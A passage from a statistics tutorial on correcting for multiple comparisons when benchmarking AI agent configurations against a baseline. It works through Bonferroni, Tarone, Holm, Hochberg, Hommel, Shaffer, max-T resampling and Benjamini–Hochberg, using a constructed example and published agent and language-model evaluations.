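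Two-sided tests make Bonferroni even more conservative for a developer who cares only about improvements. Only about half of their false positives are false winners, so the chance of a false winner with Bonferroni is at most about 2.5%. A one-sided test at 0.005 raises that limit to 5%. It lowers the cut-off from 2.81 to 2.58 standard errors and the number of tasks needed by 12%, more than twice the reduction from Dunnett's test. In the constructed example, the one-sided exact p-values are half the two-sided ones, so C (0.0030) and D (0.0033) become significant along with A and B. The developer has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the scores, and can't then claim that any configuration is significantly worse than the baseline.

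Even a one-sided test is conservative when some configurations are harmful. A configuration that is worse than the baseline by one standard error has a chance below 0.02% of passing the one-sided test, compared with 0.5% for a renamed copy. Each harmful configuration still lowers the significance threshold for the others, although it adds almost nothing to the risk of a false winner.

### P-values that come in steps

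The gaps between the exact McNemar test's possible p-values also make it more conservative at a corrected threshold. Configuration D has 24 discordant pairs. At the 0.005 level, a split of 19 to 5 is not significant (p = 0.0066), but the next split, 20 to 4, is (p = 0.0015). The test's true false-positive rate is therefore 0.15% rather than the nominal 0.5%.

The loss depends on the number of discordant pairs, so it differs between configurations. B has 25 pairs and a true rate of 0.41%, while A has 30 pairs and a true rate of 0.14%. The rates for all ten configurations in the constructed example add up to 2.6%. The steps between p-values therefore cut Bonferroni's 5% limit almost in half, even before allowing for any correlation.

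The choice of test can therefore change the number of significant results more than the choice between Bonferroni and Dunnett does. The table shows which configurations in the constructed example are significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 under each of four versions of the McNemar test.

| Version of the test | Significant configurations |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation with continuity correction | A |
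| Exact | A, B |
| Mid-p | A, B, C, D |
| Normal approximation without continuity correction | A, B, C, D |

The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the gap between wins and losses before comparing it with a normal distribution. B's statistic becomes (15 − 1)/√25 = 2.80, just short of Bonferroni's 2.807. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) argues that this version combines the drawbacks of the other approaches, because it has the exact test's low power without its guarantee. Some statistical software applies the continuity correction by default, so a developer should check the settings.

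Without the continuity correction, replacing the Bonferroni cut-off with Dunnett's changes none of the results in this example. Candidate E comes closest, with a statistic of 2.711, just below Dunnett's cut-off of 2.716.

A developer can keep the exact p-values and use a correction that accounts for the steps between their possible values. Switching to mid-p values instead would not guarantee control of the error rate.

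### Tarone's method

Robert Tarone proposed the first such method in 1990. When counting comparisons, it leaves out those with too few discordant pairs to be significant, because they can't produce false positives.

The threshold depends on how many comparisons could be significant, and that number depends on the threshold. Tarone therefore tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each k, the analyst counts the comparisons whose smallest possible p-value is at or below α/k, and stops at the first k where this count is at most k. The threshold is then α/k. At most k comparisons can produce a false positive, each with probability at most α/k, so by Boole's inequality the family-wise error rate is at most α.

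The method makes a difference in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, which reported 23 exact McNemar tests without correcting them. The study compared ways of passing information between an agent's attempts at a task, under several search methods and on four benchmarks. Four of the tests had p-values below 0.05. The smallest, 0.0026, was for an agent that explores several possible next steps and sees what it has already tried before proposing another. This agent solved 19 of 69 questions about a knowledge graph, compared with 5 for the version without that information. It solved 17 questions that the other version missed, and missed 3 that the other version solved.

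This result just misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0022. It also fails under Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, because both apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg can still count the smallest as significant if a larger p-value passes its own, looser threshold, but none does. The study described the other three results as just above the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but the second-smallest p-value is 0.031, about seven times its threshold of 0.0043.

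Bonferroni does not require the tests to be independent, so the study's objection on that ground was mistaken. A better objection here is that most of the 23 comparisons had too few discordant pairs to reach the corrected threshold of 0.0022. Only six had enough, and ten had five or fewer, which is too few for significance even at 0.05.

The study didn't use Tarone's method, but its published counts of wins and losses make the calculation possible.

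| k | 0.05/k | Discordant pairs needed | Comparisons with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 9 | 7 |

The search stops at k = 7, where seven comparisons could reach the threshold. Tarone's threshold is therefore 0.0071, more than three times Bonferroni's, which makes the result with 17 wins and 3 losses significant. The other three results with p-values below 0.05 are still not significant.

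The sum of the individual tests' true false-positive rates is an upper limit on the family-wise error rate. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0022, this limit was only 0.6%, which shows how strict the correction was here. With Tarone's threshold, it is 2.4%, still well below 5%.

The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had planned to use Tarone's method, because choosing a correction after seeing that Bonferroni narrowly fails makes a false positive more likely. The 69 questions also included 60 that a simpler agent had failed, so the gain on ordinary questions could be quite different.

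The guarantee also treats the numbers of discordant pairs as fixed and assumes that, given all of them, a configuration equal to the baseline is still equally likely to win or lose each of its own discordant pairs. This is only approximately true when comparisons share a baseline. For example, if one configuration has unusually many discordant pairs, the baseline may have done worse than usual, which would also give the other configurations more wins. The effect is probably small, but Bonferroni doesn't have this problem.

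Tarone's method can also find a result significant at one overall level but not at a more lenient one. At a level of 5.5%, the search through the same 23 comparisons stops at k = 8 instead of 7, so the threshold is 0.055/8 = 0.0069. A p-value of 0.0070 would then be significant at the 5% level but not at 5.5%. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) describes Hommel and Krummenauer's modification, which removes this inconsistency, and a version of Holm's method that uses Tarone's idea.

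### Using all the possible p-values

Tarone's method uses only the smallest possible p-value of each comparison. In the constructed example, every configuration has at least 22 discordant pairs, so all ten could reach the Bonferroni threshold and Tarone's method leaves that threshold unchanged. But the gaps between possible p-values still leave almost half of the permitted 5% unused.

Peter Westfall and Russell Wolfinger described a more general approach in 1997. It calculates how likely each test is to produce a p-value as small as the observed one, then adds these probabilities over all the tests to get the adjusted p-value. Bonferroni uses the observed p-value itself as the probability for every test, which gives m × p. For D, that is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066.

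The more precise sum for D is smaller because most of the other tests can't produce a p-value just below 0.0066. The largest possible p-value at or below 0.0066 is 0.0052 for A, 0.0041 for B and 0.0026 for E. The ten values add up to 0.044, so D is significant. C's adjusted p-value falls from 0.059 to 0.034, while E's is 0.068, still above 0.05. The exact test therefore gives the same four winners as mid-p. It also keeps its limit on the error rate, under the same condition about discordant pairs as Tarone's method.

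For the study with 23 comparisons, the same calculation lowers the smallest adjusted p-value from 0.059 with Bonferroni to 0.008. The next smallest is about 0.16, so there is still only one significant result.

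## Holm's method and others that control the same error rate

Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 allows for the possibility that all ten configurations are equal to the baseline. If one of them really differs, at most nine null hypotheses can be true, and a threshold of 0.05/9 is strict enough for those nine. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, built a method on this observation:

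1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is above that threshold, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, declare that difference significant and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on. The threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is α/(m − i + 1).
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That difference and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

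In the constructed example, Holm's method finds four significant differences where Bonferroni finds two.

| Configuration | Exact p | Holm threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p | Significant with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 0.014 | 0.014 | Yes |
| B | 0.0041 | 0.0056 | 0.041 | 0.037 | Yes |
| C | 0.0059 | 0.0063 | 0.059 | 0.047 | Yes |
| D | 0.0066 | 0.0071 | 0.066 | 0.047 | Yes |
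| E | 0.0106 | 0.0083 | 0.106 | 0.064 | No, testing stops |
| F | 0.0169 | – | 0.169 | 0.085 | No |

The other four configurations have larger p-values, so they are not significant either.

### Why the error rate stays at 5%

Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and the method produces its first false positive at step i. The i − 1 differences declared significant before that step are all real, and there are only m − m₀ real differences, so i − 1 ≤ m − m₀. Rearranging gives m − i + 1 ≥ m₀, so the threshold at step i, α/(m − i + 1), is at most α/m₀.

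A false positive therefore requires at least one true null hypothesis with a p-value at or below α/m₀. There are m₀ true null hypotheses, so Boole's inequality gives

FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m₀ = α

If seven of the ten configurations are equal to the baseline, any first false positive must occur by the fourth step, where the threshold is 0.05/7. Later thresholds are looser, but further false positives don't raise the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni limits that rate to 3.5% here, and Holm's method uses the remaining 1.5 points of the allowed 5% to detect more real differences.

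The proof makes no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, so Holm's method is valid wherever Bonferroni is. It also finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, because a p-value at or below α/m is below all later thresholds. Holm concluded that his method "ought to replace" Bonferroni's. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, agreed that it is "uniformly better". They suggested that researchers neglected it because Holm had described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses rather than adjusting p-values.

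### When Holm's method helps

Holm's method and Bonferroni compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so Holm's method finds at least one significant difference only when Bonferroni does. Switching to Holm's method therefore doesn't help a developer who needs just one better agent, but it may help a lot in finding every improvement, depending on how many of the other configurations clearly differ from the baseline.

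Holm illustrated this with ten independent one-sided tests. Four of the true effects were zero, four were six standard errors and two were three standard errors. Bonferroni detected both three-standard-error effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's method did so 56.5% of the time. Holm's method almost always detects the four largest effects first, so it tests the other two at thresholds of about 0.05/6 and 0.05/5, instead of Bonferroni's 0.05/10.

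In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a real case in which nearly every model's results differ from its baseline. They tested SpecHarness, a program that lets an agent finish a task only when independent checks confirm that it has met the requirements. Seven language models each attempted 87 tasks with and without SpecHarness, so each model served as its own baseline.

| Model | Wins–losses for SpecHarness | Exact p | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p |
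|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16–1 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13–1 | 0.0018 | 0.0083 | 0.011 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12–1 | 0.0034 | 0.0100 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11–1 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11–1 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10–1 | 0.0117 | 0.0250 | 0.025 |
| Kimi K3 | 6–0 | 0.0313 | 0.0500 | 0.031 |

All seven differences are significant with Holm's method, but only five pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071. Kimi K3 has six discordant pairs, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.031 and could never have passed the Bonferroni threshold. Holm's method tests the largest p-value at the full 0.05 because, if the other six differences are real, only one null hypothesis could still be wrongly rejected.

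Holm's method can lose its whole advantage over Bonferroni when one p-value near the start of the sorted list misses its threshold. Hommel (1988), in *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test*, gives an example with ten p-values, nine of them below 0.05. The smallest, 0.0021, passes, but the second, 0.0074, is above its threshold of 0.0056. Holm's method stops there with one significant result, the same number as Bonferroni.

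Combining Holm's method with one-sided tests helps more than using either alone. In the constructed example, Bonferroni with one-sided exact tests finds A to D, and Holm's method adds E and F. E's one-sided p-value of 0.0053 is below its threshold of 0.0083, and F's p-value of 0.0085 is below its threshold of 0.0100.

Holm also extended the method to unequal thresholds. Each null hypothesis starts with a share of α, and when the developer rejects one, its share passes to those not yet rejected in proportion to their weights. In the earlier example of unequal weights, D had a threshold of 0.025 (half of α) and the other nine configurations had 0.0028 each, which made B non-significant. With Holm's version, D passes its test and its share goes to the other nine, which raises their thresholds to 0.0056. A, B and C then pass in turn, so the same four configurations are significant as with equal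 weights. If D had failed, the others would not have received its share, and only A would have been significant.

### Confidence intervals and the direction of a difference

Holm's method is more powerful than Bonferroni's, but Holm pointed out that it can't produce smaller confidence sets. Constructing an interval means testing every possible value of the true difference, and when all ten values under test are correct, there are no false hypotheses to reject first. As a result, C is significant with Holm's method even though its corrected exact interval for the share of discordant pairs it wins still includes 50%. A developer can report Holm-adjusted p-values beside Bonferroni intervals, but should explain why they sometimes disagree.

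Bonferroni also limits the average number of false positives to 0.05 per experiment. Holm's method doesn't guarantee this, because its thresholds become looser after the first false positive.

With two-sided tests, the proof covers the error of declaring a difference where there is none, but not the error of calling a slightly worse configuration better. The second error is unlikely in a significant result, but a developer who wants a strict limit on both can follow Holm's suggestion of giving each configuration two one-sided hypotheses, "no better" and "no worse". Ten configurations then have 20 hypotheses, and the one-sided thresholds start at 0.0025. A and B still pass, but C fails because its one-sided p-value of 0.0030 is above the third threshold, 0.0028.

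### Why adjusted p-values repeat

C and D have different p-values but the same Holm-adjusted p-value, 0.047. An adjusted p-value is the lowest overall level at which the method would declare the difference significant. For D, multiplying by the seven hypotheses that remain gives 7 × 0.0066 = 0.046. But the method reaches D only if C passes first, and C needs an overall level of 8 × 0.0059 = 0.047. D therefore takes the larger value. In general,

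adjusted pᵢ = the largest of min(1, (m − j + 1) × pⱼ) for j = 1, …, i

where p₁ is the smallest p-value.

In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Five of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. The other three gaps, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points, each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

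The tie at 0.065 has the same cause as the one between C and D. The models in the other 28 pairs are at least 2.5 points apart, so these three gaps have the largest p-values of the 36, and Holm's method multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1. The first product must have been 0.065, so the smallest of the three raw p-values was about 0.022. The other two gaps have larger raw p-values but no larger products, so their adjusted p-values are also 0.065.

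The repeated 0.0036 also reflects the smallest p-value that random permutations can produce. Chandrahas probably used about 10,000 permutations, since 36 × 1/10,000 = 0.0036. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 36 and carries the result forward to every pair with a smaller product. The evidence for the five gaps may therefore differ in strength even though their values are identical.

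Bonferroni would have given the same result for all 36 pairs, but its adjusted value for the smallest of the three raw p-values would have been about 0.78, compared with 0.065 under Holm's method. The Holm value is close to the significance threshold only because 33 other pairs had already passed.

The choice of test may also explain the three non-significant gaps more than the correction does. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies and so used an unpaired test, but notes that a paired test could only have reduced the number of non-significant gaps. If pairing helped as much here as in Kotawala's comparisons of small models, all three raw p-values would fall to around 0.001 and all three gaps would be significant.

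Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *LMMR*, report even more ties. They compared a method for retrieving passages from an agent's memory with seven alternatives on three sets of questions, and applied Holm's method to the 21 comparisons. Eighteen have an adjusted p-value of 0.0052, which is 21 times 1/4,001, the smallest p-value possible with their 4,000 random draws. Two others tie at 0.11, although their ordinary 95% intervals exclude zero. One of those intervals runs from 0.05 to 1.08 points. That difference would be significant in a single test, but it isn't under Holm's method when 18 comparisons have already been found significant and three remain.

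### Closed testing

Holm's method is a special case of closed testing, a general approach that Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. For every subset of the configurations, the developer tests at the 0.05 level whether all its members are equal to the baseline. A configuration is significant only if the test result is significant for every subset that contains it.

*Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Shaffer, 1995) explains why this controls the family-wise error rate. One of the subsets contains exactly the configurations that are truly equal to the baseline. A false positive can occur only if the test rejects that subset, which happens at most 5% of the time, so no correction is needed for the other subsets, however many there are.

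Ten configurations have 1,023 subsets, and each configuration belongs to 512 of them. With Bonferroni as the test for each subset, the developer can skip nearly all of these checks. The test rejects a subset of k configurations if its smallest p-value is at or below 0.05/k, and Hommel notes that this leads directly to Holm's method. For D, two subsets show how it works:

- **D to J** has seven members and a threshold of 0.0071. Its smallest p-value is D's, 0.0066, so the test rejects it.
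- **C to J** has eight members and a threshold of 0.00625. Its smallest p-value is C's, 0.0059, so the test rejects it too.

If C's p-value had been 0.0064, the test would not have rejected the second subset, so D would not have been significant even though its own p-value is below 0.0071. This is why Holm's method has to stop at the first failure.

The developer can use any valid test for the subsets, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the results. A more sensitive test makes the whole method more powerful.

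### Hochberg's and Hommel's methods

R. J. Simes proposed a more sensitive test for a subset in 1986. Bonferroni rejects a subset only if the smallest of its k p-values is at or below 0.05/k. Simes's test also rejects it if the second smallest is at or below 2 × 0.05/k, or the third smallest is at or below 3 × 0.05/k, and so on. Several moderately small p-values can therefore lead to rejection even if none is at or below 0.05/k.

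*A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance* (Hochberg, 1988) derives a simple method from this test. It uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. If that is at or below 0.05, all the differences are significant. If not, the developer compares the next largest with 0.05/2, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is at or below its threshold. That difference and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

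Suppose two configurations have p-values of 0.040 and 0.045. Under Holm's method, neither is significant, because the smaller p-value, 0.040, is above 0.025. Under Hochberg's method, both are significant, because the larger p-value, 0.045, is below 0.05.

This extra power depends on an assumption about the tests. Simes proved that his test keeps to its stated level when the p-values are independent, and later work extended the proof to certain kinds of positive dependence. Under other kinds of dependence, the test can exceed that level. For example, two true null hypotheses might have p-values that are never both below 0.025, but whenever one is between 0.025 and 0.05, so is the other. One p-value is then below 0.025 in 5% of experiments, and both are between 0.025 and 0.05 in another 2.5%. Hochberg's method produces a false positive in all of these experiments, so its error rate is 7.5%,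 while Holm's stays at 5%.

Hommel considers such cases "rather pathological". He simulated all ten pairwise comparisons of five equal groups 20,000 times. Simes's test rejected the hypothesis that all five were equal in 4.4% of the simulations, and Bonferroni rejected it in 4.0%. Comparisons with a shared baseline are also usually positively correlated, so Hochberg's method is probably safe for them. Shaffer still advises researchers to support methods based on Simes's test with simulations or further theory when the design is unusual.

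Hommel's method applies Simes's test to every subset without Hochberg's simplification. It is more powerful than Hochberg's method but harder to do by hand. For Hommel's ten p-values, it finds three significant differences, while Holm's and Hochberg's methods each find one. In the constructed example, all three methods find differences for A to D. Shaffer reports that the differences between the methods are usually small in simulations, so a developer loses little power by choosing Holm's method to avoid the assumption.

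### Shaffer's method for comparing all pairs

When a developer compares every pair of agents, some combinations of true and false null hypotheses are impossible. If agents 1 and 2 have equal success rates, and agents 2 and 3 do too, then agents 1 and 3 must also have equal success rates. Juliet Shaffer used this fact in 1986 to improve Holm's method. At each step, her method divides α by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still be true, given how many the developer has already rejected.

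With five agents there are ten pairs. If at least one pair differs, the most equal pairs remain when one agent stands apart and the other four are equal, which leaves six. The second threshold is therefore 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9. Hommel lists the divisors for this case:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
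| Shaffer | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If Hommel's ten p-values came from all the pairs of five groups, Shaffer's method would give two significant differences, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.0074, is below its threshold of 0.0083. Hommel's method with the same logic would give five. With eleven agents and 55 pairs, the second divisor falls from 54 in Holm's method to 45 in Shaffer's.

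A more powerful version also takes into account which hypotheses the developer has rejected. Donoghue (2004), in *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups*, reports that the version's complexity had severely limited its use, and offers a way to apply it to larger problems.

Shaffer's method has no advantage over Holm's when the developer compares configurations only with the baseline. Any combination of the ten null hypotheses can be true, because whether A equals the baseline doesn't determine whether B does. After one rejection, the other nine could all still be true, so Shaffer's divisors are the same as Holm's.

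### Resampling all the comparisons together

The methods so far use only the p-values, so they can't take advantage of the correlation between comparisons. Resampling methods estimate its effect from the scores on individual tasks. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed the approach in a 1993 book, and the most common version, max-T, works as follows for ten configurations:

1. On each task, subtract the baseline's score from each configuration's score.
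2. For each configuration, calculate a statistic T: the absolute value of the sum of its differences, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With b wins and c losses, T = |b − c|/√(b + c).
3. Toss a coin for each task. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of all ten differences on that task.
4. Recalculate the ten statistics and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 R times, for example 9,999 times.

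The threshold for T is the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima. Dunnett's test is based on the same reasoning but computes the distribution of the maximum from a formula.

One coin flip per task decides whether the differences from the baseline change sign for all ten configurations. If the baseline fails a task that eight configurations solve, those eight differences change sign together, so the simulated results keep the correlation of the real ones. A separate flip for each configuration would make the simulated comparisons independent and the threshold almost as strict as Bonferroni's.

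*Efficient computation of adjusted p-values for resampling-based stepdown multiple testing* (Romano and Wolf, 2016) explains how to combine this with Holm's idea. The developer sorts the configurations by T, largest first. The first one's adjusted p-value is (x + 1)/(R + 1), where x is the number of simulated maxima at least as large as its T. For the second, the developer leaves out the first configuration and takes the maximum of the other nine in each simulation, and so on down the list. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, the developer replaces it with the earlier one. Without that rule, the last configuration's p-value would not be corrected at all, because its maximum is taken over only one statistic.

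In the constructed example, this method finds at least five significant differences. E's statistic is 13/√23 = 2.71. When the method reaches E, six configurations remain, and their individual probabilities of producing a statistic that large by chance add up to 0.047. By Boole's inequality, E's adjusted p-value is therefore at most 0.047 whatever the correlation, apart from simulation error. Holm's method gives 0.064 because it multiplies E's p-value by six, even though F, G and H are less likely than E to produce such a large statistic by chance. For F, the same sum is 0.057, so whether F is significant depends on how strongly the comparisons are correlated. With a correlation of one half, F's adjusted p-value would be just under 0.05.

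Max-T needs every agent's score on every task, and it makes more assumptions than Holm's method. As with a single sign-flip test, related tasks must share one random flip per group. Max-T also assumes that the ten differences on a task are as likely as the same differences with all their signs reversed. This isn't exactly true even when the configurations are renamed copies of the baseline. If each copy solves 90% of the tasks, the baseline will sometimes fail a task that all ten copies solve, but it will almost never solve one that all ten fail. Each configuration's own p-value is still exact, and the flips preserve the correlations, so the joint threshold should be accurate when there are many discordant pairs.

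Shuffling the scores of all eleven agents on each task is valid only if all eleven perform equally well. If some are much worse than the rest, shuffling mixes their failures into the simulated scores of the others and distorts the threshold.

The bootstrap doesn't require symmetry, but it is less reliable when there are few tasks. The developer resamples tasks, keeping all the agents' scores on each task together, and subtracts the observed average differences so that the simulated differences centre on zero. The rest of the procedure is the same.

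Westfall and Young's proof also requires subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Romano and Wolf's *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2005) replaces this condition with a requirement that the method's threshold never rise when a hypothesis is removed. Max-T meets it if the developer uses the same simulations at every step, because removing a configuration can't increase the maximum.

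Modelling the correlation helps modestly in ordinary comparisons with one baseline. Holm worked out the cut-offs for nine treatments and a control with four observations each. His method requires t statistics of 2.71 for the first treatment, 2.66 for the second and 2.60 for the third, while a step-down version of Dunnett's test requires 2.54, 2.50 and 2.45. For the last treatment, both require 1.70.

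When the remaining comparisons share no tasks, there is almost nothing to gain over Holm's method. In the study by Song and colleagues, the three nonsignificant comparisons each used a different set of questions. The smallest of the three p-values was about 0.037, which Holm's method raises to 0.110. Treating the comparisons as independent would lower the adjusted value only to 0.106.

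## Controlling the false discovery rate instead

The Bonferroni correction, Holm's method and similar procedures limit the chance of even one false positive, which requires very strict thresholds when there are many tests. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of a biologist who compares 20,000 genes between two groups of cells. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0000025, although a few false leads on a long list would do little harm. A developer who wants a shortlist of configurations for further testing is in a similar position, since one wrong entry leads to only one wasted retest.

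In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) in such cases. The FDR is the average share of false positives among the significant differences.

The share of positive results that are false is at most 1 when there is a false positive and zero when there is none, so the FDR can't exceed the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni and Holm's method therefore also limit the FDR to 5%. The two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, as with the ten renamed copies. A method that limits just the FDR can therefore be more lenient only when some configurations really differ from the baseline.

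### The Benjamini–Hochberg method

The method uses the same sorted list of p-values as Holm's, with different thresholds:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with iα/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that difference significant, along with all those that have smaller p-values, even if some of them miss their own thresholds.

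In the constructed example, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005.

| Configuration | Exact p | Threshold | Adjusted p | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0014 | 0.005 | 0.014 | Yes |
| B | 0.0041 | 0.010 | 0.017 | Yes |
| C | 0.0059 | 0.015 | 0.017 | Yes |
| D | 0.0066 | 0.020 | 0.017 | Yes |
| E | 0.0106 | 0.025 | 0.021 | Yes |
| F | 0.0169 | 0.030 | 0.028 | Yes |
| G | 0.0357 | 0.035 | 0.051 | No |
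| H | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.38 | No |
| J | 0.68 | 0.045 | 0.75 | No |
| I | 1.00 | 0.050 | 1.00 | No |

Six configurations are significant, compared with four under Holm's method and two under Bonferroni. G narrowly misses.

The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of significant results that are false positives. If the developer tests every configuration at a cut-off t, the average number of false positives is at most m × t, and dividing this by the number of significant results gives the estimate. The method uses the loosest cut-off that keeps the estimate at or below 5%. With the cut-off at F's p-value, the estimate is 10 × 0.0169 = 0.169 false positives among six results, or 2.8%. At G's p-value, it is 0.357 among seven, or 5.1%. The adjusted p-value of the i-th configuration is the smallest value of m × pⱼ/j for j = i, …, m. B and C have D's value because it is lower than their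 own.

For independent tests, the FDR is at most m₀α/m, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a proof similar to the following. Take one configuration that is equal to the baseline, replace its p-value with zero, and let r be the number of significant results the method then finds, which depends only on the other nine p-values. With its real p-value, the configuration is significant exactly when that p-value is at or below rα/m, and the total number of significant results is then r. This happens with probability at most rα/m, and each time it adds 1/r to the share of significant results that are false. Its average contribution is therefore at most α/m, whatever r is, and the m₀ such configurations together contribute at most m₀α/m. If seven of the ten configurations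 are equal to the baseline, the FDR is at most 3.5%.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also apply the method to an experiment that compared the uterus weights of mice in six treatment groups with those in one control group. The p-values were 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.101 and 0.183. Holm's method finds three significant differences and Benjamini–Hochberg finds four, because 0.028 is below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.033 but above Holm's threshold of 0.0167. The gap can be wider in larger families of tests. In a data set with 279 tests, *Multiple testing* (2026) reports 58 significant results with Benjamini–Hochberg and 36 with Holm's method.

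### What the 5% refers to

The FDR limit applies to the average over repeated experiments, not to the list from any single experiment. In a list of six, the false share can be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, but never 5%. If every experiment produced a list of six with at most one false positive, 30% of the lists could contain one and the FDR would still be 5%.

The chance of at least one false positive can therefore be well above 5%. The table shows results for ten independent comparisons. Some configurations are so much better than the baseline that their differences are always significant, and the rest are copies of the baseline.

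| Clear winners | Copies of the baseline | FDR | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5% | 13% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found the same pattern in 20,000 simulated studies with 20 outcomes each, three of which had real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg kept the FDR at 4.2%, but 10.9% of the studies had at least one false positive.

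The limit does not apply to individual configurations either. With five clear winners and five copies, if the list has a sixth entry, it is always a copy, even though the FDR is only 2.5%. The strong results lower the average for the whole list, while the errors are mostly among the results closest to the threshold. In the constructed example, A and F are both on a list with an FDR of at most 5%, but F is much more likely than A to be a false positive.

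Controlling the FDR also weakly limits the share of false positives among the significant results of a single experiment. *Multiple testing* notes that if the FDR is at most α, the probability that this share is γ or more is at most α/γ. For example, at α = 0.05, the probability that at least half of the significant results are false is at most 10%.

Correlation between tests makes the share of false positives in any one list less predictable, even if the average hardly changes. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them with true null hypotheses, at α = 0.1. The average share of false positives was about 9%, as the formula m₀α/m predicts, both for independent tests and for tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. But the standard deviation rose from 1.1 percentage points for independent tests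 to 5.2 for correlated ones, because correlated false positives tend to occur together, leaving many in some data sets and very few in others. A shared baseline often produces correlations of around 0.5, so a developer can expect the share to vary even more from one list to the next.

### How clear results loosen the test for doubtful ones

Suppose a developer tests three configurations and gets p-values of 0.03, 0.4 and 0.6. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the smallest must be at or below 0.0167, so nothing is significant. The developer then adds seven more configurations, all with p-values below 0.0001. The p-value of 0.03 is now the eighth smallest of ten, so its threshold is 0.04 and the difference is significant. Holm's method still compares 0.03 with 0.05/3 = 0.0167, because three configurations remain after the seven clear results.

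The evidence about the doubtful configuration is the same in both cases. An error counts for less among eight results because one false positive is then an eighth of them rather than all of them. This is reasonable if the developer will use all eight results together, but it is a poor reason to believe in the doubtful configuration on its own.

Configurations that are clearly worse than the baseline have the same effect in two-sided tests, because large drops in performance also count as significant differences. Developers often test versions of an agent with a tool or the memory removed. If all seven added configurations were broken like this, the doubtful one would be the only apparent improvement on the list, but it would still be tested against the looser threshold. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), a paper on brain imaging, shows that limiting the FDR over two-sided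 tests does not limit it separately for effects in each direction.

The problem grows with the number of comparisons. With five broken configurations and five copies of the baseline, independent tests would produce at least one false winner in about 7% of experiments. With 50 of each, nearly half of experiments would have at least one winner, and every winner would be false. One-sided tests for improvement avoid this, because broken configurations then have p-values close to 1. The doubtful configuration's one-sided p-value of 0.015 would be the smallest of the ten, so its threshold would be 0.005 and it would not be significant.

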